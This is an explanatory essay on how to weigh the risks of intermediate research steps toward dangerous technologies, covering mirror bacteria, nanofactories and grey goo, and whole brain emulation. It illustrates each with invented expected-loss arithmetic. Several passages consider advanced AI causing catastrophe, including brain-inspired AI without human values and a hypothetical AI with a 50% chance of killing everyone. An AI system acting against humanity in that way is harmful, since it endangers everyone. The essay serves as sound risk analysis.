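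A mirror bacterium's main difficulty would be finding food, because it could not use most of the sugars around it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues conclude that soil, water and living bodies contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Nordmann objected to arguments that rest on what nobody can rule out, but most steps in this one have a known mechanism.

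Cooper and Sweere expect medicines to help only locally. They say some existing antibiotics should still work, because these drugs don't depend on handedness. But antibiotics normally work together with the immune system, and nobody could treat a whole forest or ocean.

Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Chemists can make large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror genetic material, but nobody has assembled a living bacterium of either handedness from non-living parts.

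Other estimates sound very different. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund estimates 10 to 30 years. *Mirror life* (2025), the UK Government Office for Science's notes of a meeting of experts, records some consensus on "at least decades", though participants did not rule out a breakthrough that would speed up progress. At a meeting in Japan, a leading scientist suggested that even 100 years might not be enough. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because "at least a decade" is only a lower limit, which even someone who expects to wait a century can accept.

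The 38 researchers wanted to stop any project that aimed to create a mirror bacterium. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making two of its larger components, a complete mirror genome and a complete set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine and research, and wanted most work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness to continue.

Their two components are good milestones in one respect, because few people would need a complete mirror genome for anything other than making mirror life. It is less clear whether they are bottlenecks. If the hardest part is getting the components to work together as a living cell, someone could make all of them and still be far from making mirror life.

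### What the doubters say

Most critics accept the chemistry and question how a mirror bacterium would fare in practice. Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, report on two symposia in Japan where many of the participants were more relaxed about mirror life than the Science authors. Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, gave the most detailed reasons. Furusawa thought that the spread of mirror bacteria would depend on the balance between a shortage of food and an absence of predators. Cooper and Sweere describe the same balance, so the two sides share an equation:

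population growth = divisions per day − deaths per day

Suppose that an ordinary bacterium in a pond divides once a day on average. Predators kill bacteria at a rate of 0.8 per day and other causes kill them at 0.2 per day, so the population stays level. A mirror bacterium in the same pond has no predators, but finds only enough food to divide 0.3 times a day. Its population still grows by 0.1 per day, doubling in about a week. If it finds only enough food to divide 0.15 times a day, its population shrinks and eventually dies out. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, so a mirror population could either grow or die out.

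Furusawa also pointed out that mirror bacteria could not exchange genes with natural life, and that bacteria rarely make large evolutionary jumps without such exchanges. A mirror bacterium that lacked the genes to make an essential nutrient would probably die out before it evolved them. Furusawa concluded that the global threat might be relatively low. Cooper and Sweere find the evolutionary argument less reassuring. They note that mirror bacteria could exchange genes among themselves, and that some natural bacteria can already live on a mirror-image sugar that is rare in nature.

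Part of this disagreement arises because people have different organisms in mind. Furusawa's estimate concerns a fragile cell that can't make all its own nutrients, while the 2024 warning is mainly about a robust one. Cooper and Sweere themselves expect the first mirror bacteria to be fragile. Furusawa's argument is a good reason to worry less about an accident with the first mirror cell, but it doesn't apply to the more robust cells that might follow.

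A theoretical physicist at one of the symposia guessed that a single escaped mirror organism would have a close to zero chance of surviving. Even if that is true, a larger escape could be dangerous. If each cell had a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding a lasting population and 10,000 cells escaped, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 99.99%. This calculation assumes that each cell succeeds or fails independently. If cells fail because their surroundings contain nothing they can eat, they will all fail, however many escape.

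It is also uncertain how dangerous an infection with mirror bacteria would be. Participants at the UK meeting thought the mismatch might stop a mirror bacterium from harming its host in some of the usual ways, such as invading cells, but that nobody knew how far this would offset its ability to evade the immune system. Cooper and Sweere agree that the specialised mechanisms natural pathogens use to attack a host would probably fail in mirror form, but they think steady growth alone could do serious harm. In a letter to Science, other scientists proposed studying glycans, the sugars that coat cells, because immune systems might recognise the mirror versions.

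Some immune defences don't depend on handedness. These might make up for the ones that fail if the body's defences back one another up, but if each defence needs a signal from the one before it, a single failure could disable the whole series. Cooper and Sweere think it is difficult to model how much protection would remain, because the defences interact in complicated ways.

Several of the Japanese participants wanted experiments before regulation. One recalled a parody campaign to ban "dihydrogen monoxide", which is water, to show that anything looks dangerous if people list only its hazards. This is a fair warning, but Adamala and colleagues did consider the benefits of mirror bacteria and found few, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. Wataru Aoki, a biotechnologist at the University of Osaka, gave a better reply to that finding, arguing that risks are easy to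 imagine in advance, while people come to understand benefits only as the technology develops.

Like the critics, Jack Szostak, one of the 38, has called for more evidence. He said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that the immediate need was for better experimental evidence about whether the risks were as severe as people feared. Researchers could get some of it without making anything dangerous. Cooper and Sweere suggest using an ordinary bacterium living on mirror nutrients as a stand-in for a mirror bacterium living on ordinary ones, since the two are in much the same position.

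People on both sides have a stake in the question. Most researchers at the Japanese discussion resisted a red line that might include their own work, and Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of the audience may explain its reaction. The 2024 warning went against the earlier plans of some of the 38, which counts somewhat in its favour. The doubts justify a wide range for the probability of the worst case, but none of them shows that a robust mirror bacterium would be harmless.

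### From molecules to cells

The path to mirror life starts with single mirror molecules, which already have medical uses. Lean and colleagues report that three mirror-image drugs, which last for days in the blood instead of minutes, have completed mid-stage trials in patients. At the National Academies workshop, Philip Dawson and Romy Chakraborty said that mirror molecules offered significant benefits and few risks.

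The next milestone is making larger components. One laboratory has made parts of a mirror ribosome, as well as enzymes that copy mirror DNA. A complete mirror ribosome could in principle produce many different mirror proteins. The later milestones would be mirror machinery inside a membrane, then a cell that could reproduce under laboratory conditions, and finally a cell that could live outside the laboratory.

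Evans and colleagues (two synthetic biologists, a philosopher, a bioethicist and a social ethicist) propose five points in this sequence where society could put a barrier. The table shows how well each point meets the tests of a good milestone. Some entries are the group's judgements, and others follow from the evidence above.

| Step that a barrier would prevent | Easy to recognise? | How much of the way would remain? | Useful work lost |
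|---|---|---|---|
| Building an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Yes | Most of it | A great deal, including ordinary biology |
| Building a mirror ribosome | Yes | Nobody knows | Some, mainly easier production of mirror medicines |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane | Yes | Probably little | Probably little |
| Making a mirror cell that reproduces | Mostly, apart from cells that need a lot of help | Very little | Unclear |
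| Making one that can live outside the laboratory | Difficult to establish safely | Almost none | Very little |

Evans and colleagues favour prohibiting the building of a mirror ribosome for now. Nobody could build one without knowing it, a cell could not make mirror proteins without one, and the next barrier is much closer to a replicating mirror cell. They see a practical problem with the fourth barrier, since it is hard to imagine scientists doing all the work to reach it if they could never go on to make a replicating cell.

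Speakers at the workshop disagreed about the mirror ribosome, and the proceedings record only individual opinions. Andrew Ellington, of the University of Texas at Austin, thought creating one might be a red line because it might open a path to a system that copies itself. Nicholas Adams thought natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. Joel Schneider asked how steep the slope would be after a mirror ribosome, and said significant technical hurdles might remain. James Smith, of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, wanted unambiguous technical milestones as stopping points, with time at each to weigh the evidence.

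Ellington, Adams and Schneider could all be right, since each described only a possibility. The mirror ribosome is easy to recognise, and most of the benefits of mirror molecules so far have come without it. But if Schneider's hurdles are high, building a mirror ribosome would hardly change the chance of a mirror bacterium, like achieving the 90% advance in the earlier example. If the hurdles are low, it would be like achieving the 10% advance.

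Others would draw the main line elsewhere. Participants in the UK meeting suggested a limit on the length of mirror DNA, which would prevent a complete genome but allow the short strands that medicines need. Length is easy to measure, but no particular length is a natural limit, and a strict one would hamper people who want to store data in long mirror DNA. Daisuke Kiga, a synthetic biologist who attended one of the Japanese symposia, would permit fragile mirror cells and control the genes that could turn them into hardy ones. Most participants there similarly thought that creating such cells was acceptable as long as researchers could control them and contained them rigorously.

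Kiga's line comes very late. It works only if nobody ever adds the forbidden genes, and Kiga acknowledged the risk that somebody might "upgrade" a fragile cell. The purpose of the fragile cells is also unclear, since participants at the same symposium pointed out that mirror machinery could deliver many of the expected benefits without a full organism.

A mirror ribosome could make a mirror bacterium easier to build, but it could also give companies less reason to build one, which complicates the case against the ribosome. According to the UK notes, a key motive for making a mirror organism is to produce useful molecules in large quantities, which chemistry alone can't yet do for some of them. A mirror ribosome working in a test tube might meet much of that demand. This might reduce the risk from drug makers, but it wouldn't deter anyone who wanted the bacterium as a weapon.

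### Pauses, firebreaks and maps

Evans and colleagues treat a barrier as a place where researchers would pause while society weighed the risks and benefits and decided whether to keep the barrier or move it further down the slope. They take the idea from a 2016 National Academies report on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, such as malaria-carrying mosquitoes. The report proposed contained trials, then field trials, then monitoring after release, with a reassessment and a possible halt at each phase.

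Two responses appeared in Issues in Science and Technology. In one, a physical scientist at RAND thought the procedure was excellent for researchers who follow rules but inadequate against people who want to cause a catastrophe. Such people could not currently do the long and expensive foundational research themselves, but if legitimate laboratories did it for them, a pause near the end would come too late. The scientist therefore wanted a firebreak, a gap too wide for anyone acting illegitimately to cross, even if that meant giving up some useful science.

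The barrier that Evans and colleagues most admire is the one against heritable gene editing, which they write has held for 50 years. But Charo reminded the workshop of He Jiankui, who implanted gene-edited embryos in women. The barrier was clear enough for everyone to recognise the violation, but that did not prevent it. One violation in gene editing affects a few families, whereas one with mirror bacteria might be irreversible, so a barrier that almost always holds may not be good enough.

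The second response came from a Minnesota researcher who had worked on mirror cells and welcomed the proposal for decision points. The researcher had been working on one part of the problem and was not equipped to consider ecology or human health. Nobody on the team had that expertise, and there was no mechanism to bring it in. This suggests that a pause will achieve little if only the people who did the work take part, since an ecologist or immunologist might see a danger that a chemist would miss.

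Deciding where to place a pause or a firebreak is hard without knowing how much closer each step brings researchers to mirror life. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* describes a project by RAND Europe and RAND's Meselson Center to find out. The team plans to assess in detail the technical steps, the money and facilities each would need, and the effect of progress in neighbouring fields. It is combining a gap analysis with interviews, then using forecasts and a tabletop exercise to explore how events might unfold over the next ten years under different kinds of regulation.

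The RAND team is looking for developments that could help someone make mirror life, whether or not that was the researchers' goal. This usefully corrects the first recommendation in the *Science* paper, which concerns research with the goal of making mirror bacteria. A laboratory trying only to develop better medicines could comply with a rule based on goals and still come very close to making a mirror bacterium.

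Mapping has a drawback that the barrier approach mostly avoids. A map detailed enough to show exactly where a firebreak should go would also help someone trying to cross it. The project is working with other organisations partly to limit this danger, so the public may see only the conclusions. Outsiders would then struggle to check whether a barrier was in the right place. A coarse public map like the table above should be enough for most purposes, with the details available to a small group of reviewers.

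### What a slippery-slope argument has to show

The case for stopping before anyone makes a mirror ribosome is that it would lead to something worse, though nobody claims the ribosome itself would be a catastrophe. This is a slippery-slope argument. Evans and colleagues call a slope slippery if reaching one point essentially foretells reaching the next.

People have often predicted slippery slopes that did not happen. In the 1990s, when doctors began to test embryos for genetic disorders before implanting them, some commentators expected parents to use the tests widely to choose frivolous traits. Charo told the workshop that this never became common. The tests require in vitro fertilisation, which is expensive and unpleasant, so few people go through it for trivial reasons. Charo advised looking for such practical obstacles, or "speed bumps", before writing rules.

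So how strong must the argument be? It doesn't have to show that the slide is likely. Stopping before a step is worthwhile if

(increase in the chance of catastrophe) × (deaths in the catastrophe) > lives the step would save

Suppose that a mirror ribosome would lead to medicines that save 100,000 lives, and that an outbreak of mirror bacteria would kill a billion people. Stopping work on the ribosome would be worthwhile if building it raised the chance of an outbreak by more than 1 in 10,000.

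That threshold is low, but the risk might still fall below it, because five more things would have to happen after the ribosome. Somebody would have to decide to continue, overcome the remaining hurdles, and make a cell hardy enough to live outside the lab. The cell would then have to get out, and it would have to be as dangerous as the Science paper suggests it could be. If each of these has a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000, which is too small to justify stopping. If each has a 1 in 5 chance, the total is about 1 in 3,000, which is more than enough. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the steepness of the slope, which Schneider asked about. The five are also linked, because somebody who wanted to cause harm would be more likely to continue, make the cell hardy and release it.

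The comparison should also include the option of stopping later. If society could build the ribosome, get the medicines and then stop just as reliably before anyone enclosed the machinery in a membrane, stopping earlier would gain nothing. A sound slippery-slope argument therefore needs a reason why a later stop would be less reliable, and for mirror life there are at least two. Scientists can't take back published knowledge, so anyone who wanted to ignore the later limit would have less left to do. Evans and colleagues add that scientists and companies may by then have invested in going further.

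Early restrictions can become permanent. Participants in Japan warned that regulations on genetic modification had proved difficult to remove, and they expected the same with mirror life. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore say in advance what evidence would justify ending it, so that the pause does not become a ban.

By this standard, the argument is weak against building an ordinary ribosome, because stopping there would sacrifice a lot of ordinary biology and most of the slope would still lie ahead. It is strong against enclosing self-copying mirror machinery in a membrane, because little of the slope would remain and nobody has identified much benefit in going further. The mirror ribosome is a closer case. Because so much is at stake and the slope's steepness is unknown, there is a reasonable argument for waiting, provided somebody is trying to measure it in the meantime.

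Work on ordinary synthetic cells may provide the best measure of how quickly a mirror ribosome could lead to a mirror cell. A mirror cell should work just as its ordinary counterpart does, so if researchers spend decades failing to get from an ordinary synthetic ribosome to a self-sustaining ordinary cell, the mirror version will probably be slow too, and if they manage it in two years, it will probably be fast. But Adamala and colleagues expect a method that works for an ordinary cell to work for a mirror cell as well, once somebody can make the mirror parts. Researchers who showed that progress could be fast would therefore already have brought mirror life closer.

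## Comparing the dangers of the steps with the danger of the target

A mirror ribosome matters mainly for what it might lead to. Some other steps are harmful themselves but don't lead to anything dangerous, and a few protect people while also bringing a danger closer. To compare such steps, an assessor has to measure their effects on the same scale.

### What a step costs

When a family digs a hole for a swimming pool, somebody may fall in and break an ankle. This is the step's *direct hazard*, the harm it could do even if the family went no further. The hole also makes it more likely that the garden will end up with a pool, and the size of that increase is the step's *path contribution*. Digging may even protect people, for example if it uncovers a leaking gas pipe. Together these give

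cost of a step = direct hazard + (path contribution × expected loss from the target) − protection

The expected loss from the target is the average loss if the target exists, including cases in which it does no harm. The formula leaves out ordinary benefits, such as new medicines, which the assessor has to weigh against the losses.

Suppose a laboratory is considering an experiment that does 1 unit of direct harm on average. (The numbers are invented, and a unit could be a life, a million dollars or anything else the assessor counts.) The experiment also makes a dangerous technology easier to build, which raises the chance of a 1,000-unit loss from 10% to 12%. That increase adds 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units of expected harm, for a total of 21. If the experiment also leads to a treatment that prevents 5 units of harm, the net expected harm falls to 16.

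A safety inspector who looked only at what could go wrong in the laboratory would find 1 of the 21 units of harm. The other 20 are much harder to estimate because they depend on a rise from 10% to 12%, which nobody can measure. If the true rise were only to 10.1%, the indirect harm would be no greater than the direct harm.

A step can reduce the overall danger if it helps protect people. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) describes the idea, named by Bostrom in 2002, of speeding up technologies that make people safer and slowing down dangerous ones. The order matters because a protection does more good if it is in place before the danger arrives. But the same research can both protect people and endanger them. Research into how the immune system misses mirror molecules could help somebody design a vaccine against a mirror bacterium, or a bacterium that evades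 the vaccine.

### If somebody else would do it anyway

Researchers often defend a risky step by saying that others would take it if they didn't. Suppose there is a 90% chance that another laboratory would soon do the same experiment. If the first laboratory abstains, the chance of the 1,000-unit loss is 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 10% = 11.8%, so going ahead adds only 0.2 percentage points. The direct harm and the protection that the first laboratory adds also shrink to a tenth, since both would probably have happened anyway.

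| | Nobody else would do it | 90% chance that somebody else would |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hazard | 1 | 0.1 |
| Path contribution × loss | 20 | 2 |
| Protection | −5 | −0.5 |
| Cost of going ahead | 16 | 1.6 |

The smaller figure is correct for one laboratory deciding alone. But if ten laboratories all reason this way, each concludes that it adds very little, but together they cause the full 16 units. A regulator who could bind all ten should therefore use the larger figure.

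The defence also tends to ignore timing. If the other laboratory needed five more years, abstaining would give everyone five years to prepare.

Some people go further and argue that a careful group should act first to forestall a careless one. If the rival's version would raise the chance of the loss to 14%, the chance is 13.6% if the careful group abstains and 12% if it goes ahead. Acting first would then save 16 units, but only if the rival gives up. Success may attract rivals instead. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, the molecular-manufacturing researcher who debated Moriarty, expected that many more people would join the work once there was a general consensus that nanofactories were achievable.

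### Three dangers called nanotechnology

People have used the word "nanotechnology" in warnings about toxic dust, cheap new weapons and machines that consume the living world. These dangers differ in almost every part of the formula.

Nanoparticles are already in products such as sunscreen. A gram of titanium dioxide in particles 10 nanometres wide has about 140 square metres of surface, a little over half a tennis court, and chemical reactions happen at surfaces. Particles this small can also travel deep into the lungs. In 2008 a team led by Ken Donaldson at the University of Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes, extremely thin hollow fibres, into the abdomens of mice. Long tubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones caused much less. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to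 humans. The mouse experiment showed a way nanotubes can cause harm, but it could not show how many workers would fall ill, because people inhale nanotubes rather than having them injected.

This is a real hazard, but nanoparticles do not copy themselves. The harm can grow only as fast as factories produce them, and people can stop the factories. Phoenix thought the risks of current nanotechnology, such as industrial accidents, were most likely not catastrophic. Open Philanthropy knew of arguments that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of no such arguments about other forms of nanotechnology.

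Most nanoparticle research does little to bring nanofactories closer. A stricter limit on nanotube dust would therefore protect workers but hardly change the chance of atomically precise manufacturing (APM). Folding DNA into shapes, by contrast, does almost no direct harm but could lead to APM, if APM is feasible at all.

Unlike nanoparticles, nanofactories could copy themselves. Phoenix pointed out that if copying took a day, one nanofactory could become a billion in a month. Drexler calculated a doubling time of under three hours, at which reaching a billion would take three and a half days. Supplies would run short before then, since a billion one-kilogram factories contain a million tonnes of material. But twenty doublings would still turn one factory into a million.

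Phoenix's examples of what such factories might make include mosquito-sized machines that inject poison. New designs would come quickly, because engineers could make and test each prototype on the spot. Phoenix expected attack to be much easier than defence, so a country that saw a rival about to acquire APM might strike first. Fear of retaliation has restrained nuclear powers, but it might not restrain countries when neither knows what the other can build.

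### Why weapons come before grey goo

The best-known fear about nanotechnology is *grey goo*, a mass of tiny machines that feed on the environment and copy themselves without limit. Drexler introduced the idea in *Engines of Creation*, where he imagined atomically precise manufacturing (APM) as the work of small, mobile assemblers that copied themselves. An accident with such machines could plausibly become impossible to control.

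By 2004 Drexler had changed his view of how APM would work. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Phoenix argued that a nanofactory would not need to move about, live on natural materials or evolve. It could make another factory from refined chemicals supplied to it, much as a machine tool can make the parts of another machine tool. Someone would therefore have to design grey goo deliberately, which would be very difficult and bring them little gain. Weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract money, so Drexler and Phoenix thought the danger was mainly a matter for arms control. They still wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine.

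Ten years later Phoenix listed what grey goo would need beyond mature APM. Each machine would have to contain a tiny mobile factory, equipment for processing raw materials, a small, efficient computer and a system for gathering what it needed. It would also have to be too small for anyone to clean up easily. If these five requirements were independent and each had an even chance of being met within some period, the chance of meeting them all would be about 3%.

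The requirements are probably not independent, however, which weakens the argument slightly. A poison-carrying mosquito would also need to be small and mobile and to have its own computer. An arms race could therefore supply some of the parts for grey goo, so weapons are a possible step towards it as well as a direct hazard. Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make grey goo eventually, even though it would serve no practical purpose.

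Grey goo would also be easier to notice than the stories suggest, because of its heat. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that machines that quickly consumed the living world would give off a great deal of it. They would have to take around 20 months to keep the rise in global temperatures to about 4°C.

| | Nanoparticles | Weapons made by APM | Grey goo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed first | Nothing, since they exist | Nanofactories | Nanofactories, plus machines that can feed and copy themselves outdoors |
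| Who would pay for it | Ordinary manufacturers | Armed forces | Almost nobody |
| How the harm grows | With the amount produced | With the number of factories and the wars they lead to | By itself, until heat, shortages or people stop it |

Drexler and Phoenix's ranking holds up well because it depends mostly on motives and on the number of things that have to work. The ranking doesn't mean grey goo would do less damage. If grey goo were 100 times less likely than an APM war and 100 times worse, the expected losses would be equal, and the case for dealing with weapons first would depend on their arriving earlier.

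How people reach APM may matter as much as whether they reach it. Phoenix compared a secret government project with slow, open development by hobbyists and academics, and came to think the open route was safer. Open development would lack a military purpose and be less likely to give one country a decisive lead. The simple formula leaves out this advantage because it uses a fixed expected loss from APM. Suppose encouraging hobbyists raised the chance of APM from 10% to 15% but halved the expected loss from 1,000 units to 500. The chance multiplied by the loss would fall from 100 units to 75, even though APM had become more likely.

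### When a by-product may be worse than the target

Whole brain emulation might do more good than harm if it worked, but research that stopped halfway could still leave a dangerous technology behind.

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the task into scanning a brain, turning the images into a model, and running the model. They listed eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation, from whole brain regions down to quantum effects. They concluded that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough.

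Scanning has since improved the most. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks it is possible in about five years for $100 million.

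Recording what neurons do has proved harder. Schons reports that the best recording of any adult animal's brain covers a few minutes of activity in half of a worm's roughly 300 neurons.

The size of a simulation can hide how much is missing from it. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/120th of natural speed. But they had extrapolated the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show single cells. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a more detailed model of nearly ten million neurons in the outer layer of a mouse's brain.

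According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom worries in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that researchers trying to copy a brain may learn enough to build brain-inspired artificial intelligence before they succeed. A useful AI needs only some of the brain's methods, whereas an emulation needs all the ones that matter. The AI might have a brain's abilities without human values, and its designers might not understand it as well as they would a system they had planned from the start.

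This could make the research harmful even if its goal is good. Suppose that a programme has a 10% chance of producing a faithful emulation first, which would prevent 50 units of loss, and a 20% chance of producing brain-inspired AI first, which would cause 40. On average it prevents 5 units and causes 8. (These numbers are invented too.)

Eon Systems' virtual fly shows how much easier it is to produce useful behaviour than a faithful copy. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model sends only a few signals, for actions such as turning and grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move. The simulated visual system has almost no effect on what the fly does.

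The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body like this could make even random signals look like the behaviour of a fly. The foundation, which works on ways to test emulations, wants proof that the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. An AI developer would not need that proof, because it could sell a half-copied brain that did its job well with some help from machine learning.

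But the fly also supports a reply to Bostrom, because its walking came from ordinary machine learning and its copied brain added little. Models like this one also leave out almost all learning, and the way brains learn is probably what AI developers would most like to copy. A wiring map alone is much less useful to them. The complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain presented in September 2026, should help modellers replace some of Eon's trained controllers with real circuits, which would make the model more faithful but not more capable as an AI.

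A second reply is to choose research that favours the target over the by-product. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares AI built from scratch, brain-inspired AI and emulation. It recommends work on tiny probes that record what happens inside neurons, because emulation needs this detail more than brain-inspired AI does. This seems a sensible way to choose projects, but AI developers might still find a use for the same recordings.

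It is also unclear how much protection an emulation would provide. Some hope that emulated people would keep human values and could help make later AI safe. *Superintelligence 27* gives Bostrom's doubts, including that humans are often not very nice and that AI may still follow, so the world would face two dangerous transitions. If going straight to advanced AI carried a 10% risk, and emulation carried a 4% risk but lowered the later AI risk to 7%, the combined risk of the emulation route would be about 10.7%.

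Since 2014 the by-product has probably become a smaller part of the total. AI has advanced very quickly without copying brains, and Schons expects the first human emulation to take decades. Brain research is therefore unlikely to decide whether powerful AI arrives, much as the laboratory in the earlier example adds little if others would do the experiment anyway. The hoped-for protection also shrinks, because an emulation can't help with an AI that arrives before it. Schons took up the subject mainly hoping to make AI safer, but is now less certain that it will and gives more weight to medicine and basic science.

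### Flawed emulations

Unlike a failed rocket, a faulty copy of a brain might feel something. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts many neurons at once and affects mood, pain and alertness. An early emulation could have accurate circuits for pain without the chemistry that normally dampens it, and might be unable to tell anyone it was in pain.

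In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed that we assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Researchers would follow the rules for live mice when working with emulated ones, and could give them virtual painkillers. This rule is reasonable for a detailed copy, but it would also give a human's protections to the Fudan simulation, whose wiring was guessed and which probably has no experiences. The rule therefore needs some threshold of accuracy.

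Even a small chance of suffering could matter if a laboratory ran many copies of an emulation. If a faulty emulation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering and the laboratory ran it a million times, the expected number of episodes of suffering would be 100. But the runs would be nearly identical, so either almost all of them would involve suffering or almost none would. Running fewer copies would limit the harm if the emulation did suffer, while a better understanding of which models can suffer could prevent it.

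Emulations could also reduce suffering, if scientists used them to replace some experiments on living animals. A very inaccurate emulation might produce only noise and have no experience. The worst stage could therefore come late, when an emulation works well enough to feel something but not well enough to feel as the original animal would. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to emulate worms, fish larvae and flies accurately before they attempt mammals. They recommend this for scientific reasons, but it would also mean that many of the early failures were emulations of animals that probably have less capacity to suffer.

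### Dangers of waiting and dangers of moving

Avoiding a dangerous step can also be dangerous if the present situation is. Bostrom uses the term *state risk* for a risk that builds up for as long as a condition lasts. An asteroid impact is an example, because the chance of being hit grows with every year we go without a defence. A *step risk* comes from making a transition, and we take it once, however slowly or quickly we move.

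Suppose that a civilisation faces a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. Over 50 years the total is

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Over 50 years, a technology that carried a single 5% risk and then removed the yearly danger would be safer than doing nothing. If it only halved the yearly danger, the total risk would be about 9.6%, slightly worse than doing nothing. Over a century, the technology that halved the danger would be safer, with a total risk of 14% compared with 18% for doing nothing.

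The civilisation can also delay the step. If it takes the same step after 50 years, it runs both risks, about 14% in total, so waiting makes sense only if it makes the step safer. With these numbers, each year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the step risk by about 0.2 percentage points. If five years of research could halve the step risk to 2.5%, the total risk would be about 3.5%, lower than the risk of acting at once or of never acting.

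*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligent AI, which could reduce most other risks if it went well. The paper concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others, and to increase it otherwise. This is a useful first approximation, but it uses the whole risk from AI where it should use the part that waiting would remove. A large step risk gives no reason to wait if waiting won't reduce it and somebody will take the step eventually, while a small one can justify a delay if it is falling fast.

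Estimates of both dangers are very uncertain. Bostrom judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27* includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei, based on the absence of visible alien civilisations. Something seems to stop planets from producing them. If that obstacle lies in our future, it probably isn't an AI that spreads through space, because we would see such AIs elsewhere. Other dangers would then deserve more weight. But if the obstacle is already behind us, for example because the hard part was the origin of life, we can learn very little about our own risks from not seeing aliens.

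### Technologies that could avert or cause a catastrophe

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, considers technologies that could greatly improve human life or destroy civilisation. Baum compares developing one to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse to play, but somebody who was poor and seriously ill might accept. Whether a civilisation should take such a risk likewise depends on how bad things would be without the technology.

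One of Baum's examples is cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly when people were least able to cope. The technology would reduce the harm from warming but create a state risk that lasted as long as the greenhouse gases did.

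Baum cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is 0.1% to 1% each year, and concludes that over hundreds or thousands of years it is virtually certain. Over 500 years, that is true at the higher rate, which gives a 99% chance, but the lower rate gives 39%. The case against spraying therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right and on how long the spraying would have to last.

In another example, advanced AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Launching the AI seems better if a successful AI would remove all the other dangers. If it only halved the risk from them to 30%, the total risk with AI would be 65%. The 60% risk might also be spread over centuries, which would leave time to reduce it in other ways.

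Baum also asks whether humanity should accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling its population, with no loss in quality of life, and a 49% chance of extinction. Accepting would maximise the expected population. But after ten such gambles in a row, the expected population would be 22% larger and the chance that anyone was still alive would be about 1 in 840. Few people would call that a success, so an expected total is a poor guide when one of the outcomes is extinction.

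The dilemma is less severe if there are other ways to reduce the danger. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions reduces both the harm from warming and the danger of a sudden halt to spraying. Baum also recommends nuclear fusion and sustainable design, which could reduce environmental risks without adding a comparable one. More generally, Baum suggests improving living conditions so that people are less tempted to take desperate risks.

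### Harms that nobody has listed

All these calculations leave out any harm the assessor has not thought of. In the late 1920s chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators because, unlike the gases then in use, they were neither poisonous nor flammable. It did not occur to the chemists that CFCs might destroy ozone. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are stable enough to drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

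*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. It calls people's tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones the Lucretius problem. The paper is about advanced AI, but its proposal would suit any technology without an accident record.

They want one team to write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. The US government's terrorism insurance programme does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the explosive, the wind and the area affected so that insurers could work out which of their customers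 would be in that area.

The assessor then uses the underwriters' estimates in the usual sum of probability times severity. Suppose the records show one accident every five years, costing 10 units each time, which is an expected loss of 2 units a year. If the writers describe a catastrophe costing 5,000 units, and the underwriters put its chance at 1 in 1,000 a year, the catastrophe adds 5 units a year, for a total of 7. An assessor who used only the records would miss more than two thirds of the expected loss.

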